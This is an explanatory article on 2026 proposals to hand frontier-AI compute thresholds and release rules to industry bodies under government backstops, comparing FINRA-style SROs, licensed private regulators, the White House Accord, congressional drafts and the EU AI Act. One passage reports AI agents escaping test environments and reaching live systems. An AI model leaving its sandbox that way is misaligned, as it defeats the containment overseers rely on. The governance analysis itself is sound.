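# Delegating AI compute and deployment rules to industry bodies with government backstops

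## What does it mean to share rule-setting between an industry body and a government?

Governments sometimes let an industry partly regulate itself. A private organisation, which the companies fund and partly run, drafts rules and checks that its members follow them, while a public agency keeps the power to approve, replace and enforce those rules. In the United States, for example, the rules on stockbrokers' daily conduct come largely from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2026 executives and policy experts proposed a similar arrangement for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence.

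An industry body is any private organisation in which developers take part in setting rules or standards, whether or not a government supervises it. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a supervisor, a government agency that approves the rules or sends them back and reviews the SRO's decisions. A backstop is a power that the state keeps to use if the body fails to act, acts badly or its members disobey it. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) treats the Frontier Model Forum, to which most leading developers belong, as an early form of SRO. The Forum coordinates risk management among its members, but it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

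### Thresholds and release decisions

Two kinds of rule are candidates for delegation. One is the training-compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a model or its developer falls under the rules. Training compute is usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the simple arithmetic steps used to train a model, and a threshold might be 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the higher figure. As Hadfield and Clark (2023) recount in *Regulatory Markets*, developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the data were biological sequences, and operators had to report computing clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The Trump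 administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

The other candidate is the deployment limit, a rule on whether and when a developer may use or release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

Both kinds of rule concern frontier developers, the companies whose models meet the test for the most capable class, but there is no agreement on the test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced in existence. This definition is sensible but hard to apply before a model has finished training. Thomas would look at compute, revenue and research spending.

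Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run or alter them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. Releasing such a model is close to final, because a later order to suspend it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

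A threshold determines who must follow the rules, so it is awkward to delegate to an industry body. Whoever sets it also decides who pays fees, who submits to tests and, in a membership body, who gets a vote. Existing members could raise the threshold to exempt one of their own, or lower it so that a small rival bears the same compliance costs as a large company. But a legislature or agency can set it without much help from industry, because the decision comes up rarely, requires few trade secrets and produces a number that outsiders can debate.

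Keeping the threshold up to date is harder. Ball notes that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, and that many existing thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run. Developers also adjust their models' weights almost weekly, which makes it hard to say what counts as a single model. He would regulate the firm instead of the model.

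A deployment limit requires a judgement about one model, usually made in a hurry. The developer holds the evidence and loses sales if release is delayed, and other members of the industry body may pick up its customers. The standard also tends to be vague. Schuett and colleagues distinguish specific rules, which are easy to enforce but go out of date quickly, from high-level principles, which adapt better but cost more to enforce. A compute threshold is about as specific as a rule can get. A release test may well depend on a phrase such as "high confidence", which Hadfield and Clark use in an example about models that could help terrorists make toxins, so it matters a great deal who decides what level of confidence is high enough. The state can therefore keep control of the threshold fairly cheaply, but to keep control of the release decision it needs its own testers, or someone else's that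 it has reason to trust.

### Who holds which power

Making a rule work takes at least seven separate powers: proposing it, approving it, amending it, deciding whom it covers, testing compliance, punishing breaches and hearing appeals. A government can give some of these to an industry body and keep the rest, so "the industry writes its own rules" can describe very different arrangements.

Thomas's account of FINRA shows how finely an industry body and a government can divide power over an industry's rules. FINRA drafts the rules. A minor change takes effect on publication, and for 60 days the public may comment and the SEC may reverse it. A wholesale revision must first go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the trade. A broker who objects can appeal within FINRA,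 then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Congress requires firms that want to trade securities for customers to join FINRA.

The table sets this beside four other arrangements. Its SRO column follows Thomas, and its column on licensed regulators follows Hadfield and Clark.

| Power | Voluntary industry standards | Supervised SRO | Competing private regulators with state licences | Private technical standards with legal effect | Direct regulation by an agency |
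|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a rule | Developers, alone or through an industry body | The SRO | Government sets the outcomes; each regulator writes its own requirements | Committees of a standards body | The agency |
| Approving it | The developers themselves | The supervisor | Government, by licensing the regulator | The standards body; a law or an agency then recognises the text | The agency, within its statute |
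| Amending it | Developers, at any time | The SRO, subject to the supervisor, which may also modify rules | The regulator changes its methods; government changes the outcomes | The standards body; the state chooses whether to recognise the new version | The agency |
| Deciding whom it covers | Each company, by joining or staying out | The legislature | Government, which obliges firms to buy from a licensed regulator | The legislature or an agency | The legislature, with details for the agency |
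| Testing compliance | The company, or an auditor of its choice | The SRO | The private regulator; government audits the regulator | The agency or outside assessors, depending on the law | The agency |
| Punishing breaches | Nobody directly; an agency may pursue a broken public promise | The SRO, and the supervisor alongside it | The regulator can fine the firm; government can revoke the regulator's licence | The agency or a court | The agency or a court |
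| Hearing appeals | Nobody | The SRO, then the supervisor, then a court | A dissatisfied firm can switch regulators | A court | A court |

In every column except the voluntary one, the state decides whom the rules cover. An industry body that could set its own compute threshold would be able to decide this itself, which FINRA cannot do.

Voluntary standards are slightly more enforceable than the table suggests. In a 2026 White House commitment, leading developers promised internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee for oversight. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, could punish a company that broke such a public promise. The companies still choose their own auditors, whom the government does not license.

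Private technical standards are the most familiar form of this arrangement, though the least visible. Makers of aircraft software can satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by following DO-178C, a standard written and published by a private association called RTCA. Hadfield and Clark see no great problem there, since everyone agrees that aircraft should not crash. They doubt that the method would suit AI, where a standard on bias, for example, involves a choice between values. They also find that existing AI standards lack detail. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, a company must adopt objectives such as fairness and assess its impacts against them, but it has to work out for itself what fairness requires of its system. The public also has to pay to read these standards; Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them. AI standards can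 be more specific, however. A Chinese standard for generative AI requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones.

Some in the AI industry support direct regulation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has called for binding rules like those the FAA applies to aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Its commentator suspects that the industry welcomes only regulation it has designed. Real regulators combine direct regulation with other approaches, and even the FAA uses a software standard that comes from an industry body.

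### Regulators for hire

Two proposals would replace an SRO's single body with competing regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first set out one of them in a preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under this proposal, the government sets the goals of regulation and licenses several private regulators to meet them. Each AI company must buy the services of one regulator and may switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how far they meet the government's goals, because each must meet them to keep its licence.

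In Hadfield and Clark's worked example, the goal is to stop frontier models from helping people make biological weapons. The government sets a deadline by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. A public expert group licenses these companies, re-examines them as methods improve, and can suspend or revoke their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect the fees from these contracts to draw investment into testing tools, which they think public agencies are badly placed to invent.

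The main difficulty, which Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, is that when only two or three companies build a given type of AI, there is too little business to keep several regulators operating and afraid of losing clients. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, so frontier AI is close to this case. A regulator that depends on a handful of customers also has a strong incentive to please them, and Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis as a warning of what happens when nobody oversees such regulators. Thomas also objects that the expert group would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether a licensed tester's results are any good, so the state would end up paying for the work twice.

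Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed an optional version of the idea. Under his plan, a government commission licenses private bodies that can show technical competence and independence from industry. A developer may apply to one of them for a certificate, and the body audits the developer once a year against published safety and security standards. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the model cannot sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates for wrongful injury. This safe harbour lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards.

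The commission can also revoke the private body's licence, which immediately ends protection for every developer that body has certified. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt, but he intends it to be, so that careful companies will avoid a lax certifier for fear of losing protection because of a careless company's actions.

Thomas thinks the threat works only in a body with many members, where companies have reason to watch one another, but Ball also wants small bodies for niches such as open-weight models. Independence is another weak point, because the people able to run these bodies will come partly from the frontier companies and may still own shares in them. Ball suggests forcing them to sell their shares, or capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. For release decisions, the most important feature is that the system is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its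 certifier's verdict can give up the safe harbour and release the model anyway.

### The case for delegation and the case against

Thomas argues for delegation on grounds of expertise, pay, speed and competition. The information a regulator needs is either a trade secret or known only to company employees. A body funded by industry fees can pay those people market wages, and it can update a test without waiting for Congress. Above all, a company that tests longer than its rivals releases later and loses customers, so each company cuts its precautions. Compulsory membership would hold them all to one standard, and a statute would let them agree on it without breaking antitrust law.

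Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, also doubts the government's capacity. His abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes existing public systems as unsuited to detecting the risks or judging the developers' remedies. The argument about pay is weaker, because even Ball, who does not favor a central regulator, concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have by most accounts hired well on government salaries. The argument about competition is the strongest of the four, although it supports any compulsory rule, including one that an agency writes alone.

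Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues against industry self-governance in *Slippery slop*. She recalls that Meta set up self-governance schemes from about 2018, which in her view served mainly to keep government away, while the company concealed evidence that its products harmed children. She would rather enforce existing law, require testing and set up independent supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three former officials and policy specialists for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. It proposes letting developers pay for shared testing equipment but keeping industry money out of the writing of standards. Hadfield and Clark object that private committees end up making choices about risk and benefit that voters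 cannot reverse, a problem they call the democratic deficit.

Thomas concedes that capture, in which a regulator comes to favor the interests of those it regulates, is a real danger. But he argues that developers already shape policy through lobbying that the public never sees, and that a formal process with public comment would be an improvement. That may be true if the supervisor has staff who can understand a test report and a law to judge it against. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts an SRO only as one part of AI regulation. The reason, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, is that FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed and is overseen by the SEC, while American AI policy has neither a comparable body of federal law nor an agency with the capacity to administer one.

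## Who has proposed an industry body for frontier AI, and what exists so far?

In June 2026, American officials wanted to restrain a new Anthropic model but had no law on AI releases to use, so the Commerce Department turned to export controls. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, the government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic then temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, perhaps because it could not tell which users were foreign and could obey the order only by switching the models off for everyone. OpenAI later made significant changes to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request before releasing it.

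Both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the safety problems officials had found. Thomas (2026) adds in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. These negotiations set no rule, so the next developer with a powerful model could not look up what it had to show, to whom, or how long the review would take.

The government also had reasons to dislike the episode. The administration had publicly championed deregulation and resisted anything like a Food and Drug Administration for AI, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported on 16 July that officials privately admitted they could not leave frontier models entirely alone. Financial firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. Then the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American systems, and AI shares fell. David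 Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models.

The restrictions also conflicted with the president's own policy. At the start of June, Trump had signed an executive order for voluntary government reviews of frontier models before their public release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that officials had finished the framework for these reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August. They were about to brief Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on it, but would not say whether they would publish it. Other companies might therefore have to decide whether to take part without having read the framework.

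The federal government's main centre for testing frontier AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It already tests some models before release by agreement with their developers, and Semafor expected the new framework to resemble that work. But CAISI was poorly placed to take on more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that its director, Chris Fall, had left and it had no permanent head.

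### The proposals of April to July

Thomas published the first detailed plan for an SRO on 29 April, before any of this. Under the plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above a certain size to join the SRO. The agency would then recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that SRO, which would have meant bringing in Elon Musk's xAI, the one major developer outside the Forum. The SRO would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and would not cover copyright or job losses.

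Thomas also made a political argument for an SRO. Companies and their allies want Congress to override state AI laws, but they need votes from people worried about safety. Safety advocates cannot get binding rules if the industry blocks all legislation. An SRO would give companies one national set of rules that they help write, and give safety advocates a government that can enforce those rules. The bargain needs both parts, so later proposals can be judged by how much government enforcement they kept.

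OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would rely on CAISI rather than an industry body, making it a permanent institution with its own statute and funding from Congress. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, so the pressure on it would come from publicity and any penalties Congress attached to the reporting duties. Congress would also override state laws on the same frontier risks.

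Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), also from June, is closer to Thomas's article and links to it. It proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. At first, outside auditors would check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework. Tests against common standards would begin once the FARO had some. Until then, a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework, although Google lists subjects that every framework should cover.

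Dario Amodei proposed a more powerful public agency in June. According to Axios's summary, it would be a federal body like the aviation regulator and could, from its first day, block a model's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the Financial Times for something closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a US-led forum that would certify countries and companies. Those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

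Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, returned to the idea of an industry body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. Under his plan, developers would at first voluntarily share models with a standards body for up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to enter the American market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. According to Thomas, Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

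Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the plan, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". But Axios found that the heads of the three companies still differed on whether government alone should have the final word. They could easily welcome a voluntary start because it would not commit anyone to the mandatory stage.

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, and technology and finance companies would have a larger role in setting safety standards. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and one said Trump had not yet seen the plan. According to Claims Journal, it was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or what the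 SEC would do.

The table compares the six plans and lists Thomas's later revision in a separate row. All are proposals except the Treasury plan, which is known only from press reports.

| Plan | Supervisor | Funding of the industry body | Its board | Voluntary or mandatory start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, 29 April | A new federal agency | Fees from developers | One seat for each member company, plus independent directors | Mandatory, by statute |
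| OpenAI's CAISI blueprint, 2 June | No industry body; CAISI does the testing | None | None | Voluntary tests, mandatory once CAISI is ready; CAISI cannot block a release |
| Google's FARO, June | Left open: Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Industry | Independent directors and industry representatives | Developers of frontier models become members; audits of procedure come first |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency, June | No industry body; a federal agency decides | None | None | Mandatory, with power to block releases from the first day |
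| Hassabis, 14 July | The federal government; no single agency named | Mostly industry | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Voluntary, then mandatory for the American market |
| Treasury plan, reported in July | SEC | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas, revised, 30 July | An agency built from CAISI, within Commerce | A levy on providers of computing power | Independent majority; members elect the industry's governors | Mandatory by statute; a voluntary forerunner could come first |

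In April, Thomas wanted to leave CAISI as it was, but by July he thought its model testers should become the core of the new supervisory agency because they already had the expertise. He objects to the Treasury's choice of the SEC because, although it knows more than anyone about supervising SROs, it lacks the technical staff and security arrangements to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still private in July, so the SEC's usual work with companies that sell shares to the public hardly applied to them.

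Google also wants other governments to recognise a FARO's approval automatically, and Hassabis sees his proposed body as a first step towards international standards. A Lawfare podcast on the July proposals raised the concern that allies may be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set standards for them.

### The companies go ahead without a supervisor

By September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments, and some had reached live systems. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the month, reports that Amodei responded with an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities. He asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so the leading developers could agree on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission,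 said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, which might look like an attempt to keep out competitors.

OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies would set up the body on their own, without government oversight. It said they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

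Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the proposed body's tentative name and explains why the companies changed their plan. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The draft may have grown out of the Treasury plan, though that is a guess. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, said it had not independently verified the report.

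The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies reportedly modeled it on FINRA, but without a supervisor or a statute it would be a voluntary industry body, much like the Frontier Model Forum with more detailed standards. Meta and xAI could stay out, and a founder that disliked a test result could release its model and resign. Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers had yet to be set out. Without legislation, the founders could give it little more than the power to expel a member, publish a member's failure, or impose penalties that members had agreed to by contract.

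A voluntary body is in tension with OpenAI's own blueprint. In it, OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately decide the rules, and that companies acting alone should not. The companies can fairly answer that they asked for a supervisor and did not get one. A voluntary body could also do useful work before Congress acts, since a test that several developers have already tried is easier to write into law than an untried one.

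That head start has a drawback. Thomas observes that developers who take part early gain an advantage in setting norms, which are likely to survive when the state later recognises the body. His own proposal involves the government from the beginning. The president would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organise private industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would exempt them from antitrust liability, CAISI would approve their testing guidelines, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the guidelines. None of this would need a new statute. Under the plan reported in September, developers would set the first norms without CAISI's approval and would not get the antitrust protection.

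No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

### The White House Accord

The administration soon produced its own, less extensive agreement. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, and Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the heads of the laboratories to the White House. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitment that the Cato Institute had welcomed.

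The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text. The internal controls are to monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The internal team and the independent auditor check those controls, and the board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems they report. The signatories also agree to meet and establish common standards, and they say it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

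The auditor has to determine only whether a company's controls are operating as the company intended, and the audit reports go to the company's own board. The Accord sets no compute threshold and no level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back, so it leaves the rules on both coverage and release to developers.

Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm compares it with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. It also warns that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development, and the firm does not suggest that the president's signature protects the companies.

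On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due around 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement. One of the force's four leaders is Ferguson, whose commission might be able to enforce the Accord's promises.

The Accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to a White House statement quoted by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies would also announce by then how they planned to implement their internal controls, including controls to stop models reaching computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31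 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do not make it binding. The reported statement did not include the contents of the minimum standards or a date for the first audit report. An auditor hired at the end of December would have had a month to examine the controls before the board committee was due to meet, so the committee could not have had much outside evidence for its first review.

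### What Congress has in front of it

Only Congress can make membership in an industry body compulsory nationwide, and it had not done so by early December. The most advanced comprehensive proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, first released on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the draft as a way to gather comments before formally introducing a bill.

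The draft would put existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Industry would temporarily get its half of the bargain Thomas describes. One safety group found the other half inadequate, telling Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

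Like OpenAI's blueprint, the Obernolte plan relies on CAISI. In the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (24 November 2026) reports that the centre would develop and test rules for the safe use of AI and monitor the industry, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Thomas puts a good AI engineer's annual pay at about $1 million, so the whole budget would hire a hundred of them and leave nothing for computing power. CAISI could pay less or borrow experts from other agencies, but its budget would still be far smaller than FINRA's, which is about $1.3 billion.

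House Republicans hoped to pass the bill before 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump remains president, so a bill from the new Congress will need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

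Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds both Democratic and Republican support for bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk management framework. The FRONTIER Act, before Congress in October, would cover many of the same subjects as the Accord, including internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation. Passing it would turn some of the companies' September promises into legal duties, but that alone would not give an industry body power to write rules.

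Other Democratic plans move further from an industry body. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 7 October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, had gone further on 1 October. Under her plan, every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

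Jayapal's proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company". But it weakens one argument for an SRO. Charter fees would fund her proposed authority, so the industry would pay for its own regulation without getting a vote on the rules. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same funding and freedom to hire. He doubts it ever would, because Congress has repeatedly given the whole package to SROs but never to a direct regulator.

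The new majorities had not agreed on a plan by December, or even on which committees should write one. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel, to protect their own jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues expect that the states may move faster, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November.

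## What do laws in Europe and the American states already leave to private bodies?

Congress has not yet given an industry body any power over AI, but lawmakers in Europe, California and Illinois have already delegated parts of AI oversight to people outside government. Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, outside experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Private standards bodies write the Act's technical standards for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. The American measures delegate less. California will let private organisations check AI systems by their own methods, and Illinois legislators voted to make the largest developers pay for a yearly audit.

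### The European code for general-purpose models

The AI Act describes the duties of model developers only in general terms. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data since August 2025. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can change. But the Act does not list the tests a developer must run or define how much risk is acceptable.

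The code of practice supplies some of this detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 other participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Developers commented alongside academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups, but the thirteen decided what went in. The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, but they delivered it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began.

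The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains twelve commitments in three chapters, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, and the transparency chapter includes a form to fill in. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and it comes closest to a deployment limit. A developer that signs it must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and hold a model back if its risk is higher. The developer chooses that level but must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

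On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the European Commission and a board of member-state representatives declared the code adequate. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs can show that it obeys the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if it used its own methods. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must prove in some other way that it has met them.

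About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral (Kroet, Euronews, 2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty the code offers. Meta still declined, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025).

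Meta refused to sign the code but is still bound by the Act. It also gave up some influence, because the signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the code consistently. Developers had no control over the drafting, but those that signed can now discuss with their regulator what the text means in practice. By contrast, a company that stays out of the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would not have to meet any federal requirement instead.

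As a backstop, Article 56 of the Act also let the Commission set common rules itself if the experts did not finish by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found their work inadequate. The Commission would have had to consult a committee of member states, but it would not have needed a new law. Developers knew this throughout the drafting, which probably gave them a reason to help finish the code, since they could expect less say over rules that officials wrote alone.

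The code has not yet had a serious test. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers only on 2 August 2026, and it must wait until August 2027 for models on the market before the duties began. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Until the Commission investigates a provider, it will be unclear how much proof it will demand from Meta, or how it will treat a signatory that sets a very tolerant level of acceptable risk.

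### Technical standards for high-risk systems

The Act regulates other AI systems by their use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess credit or price life insurance, and those that are safety components of products such as toys or lifts. Their developers must meet requirements that cover, among other things, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Few of these systems are frontier models. But a future standard for frontier models could use the same procedure, because the Act lets developers rely on the code of practice only until such a standard exists.

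The Commission first asks for standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations from European countries. Committees of experts, many of whom work for companies, draft the text, and the national organisations approve it. The Commission then checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 of the Act then gives this harmonised standard a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it does not.

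Developers don't have to use harmonised standards, but a developer that doesn't use one must work out for itself what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy under the Act and defend its answer. For some biometric systems, it must also pay an outside assessor, whereas a developer that applied the standards could assess the system itself.

As a backstop, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and give the same presumption. It can do this if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that fall short of the request or neglect fundamental rights. It must withdraw the specifications once a suitable harmonised standard appears.

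In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to prepare before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline and moved their target into 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with fixed final dates in case they never arrived. The start of these legal duties would then have depended partly on how quickly private committees worked.

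The European Parliament and the member states accepted the delay but rejected the link to the standards. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products such as toys and medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500 reports that the law's recitals attribute the delay to both late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also advises companies not to expect another extension, since the new dates do not depend on the standards.

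The delay will have effects after December 2027 because a system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. Companies therefore have 16 more months to launch hiring or credit software that may never have to comply.

The duties could legally have started without the standards, which are optional. The Commission could also have written common specifications, but that takes much the same expertise as writing the standards, and legislators chose to move the dates instead. A power to replace a private body's rules is of little use at short notice unless the government employs people who can write the replacement.

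The code of practice took less than a year to complete after drafting began in autumn 2024, perhaps because its thirteen experts did not need the agreement of national organisations across Europe. The comparison is not quite fair, because the code covers far fewer companies and is less technical. Still, a frontier AI body that needed broad consensus for each new test could easily fall behind the models it was meant to assess.

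### How California's SB 813 lost its liability shield

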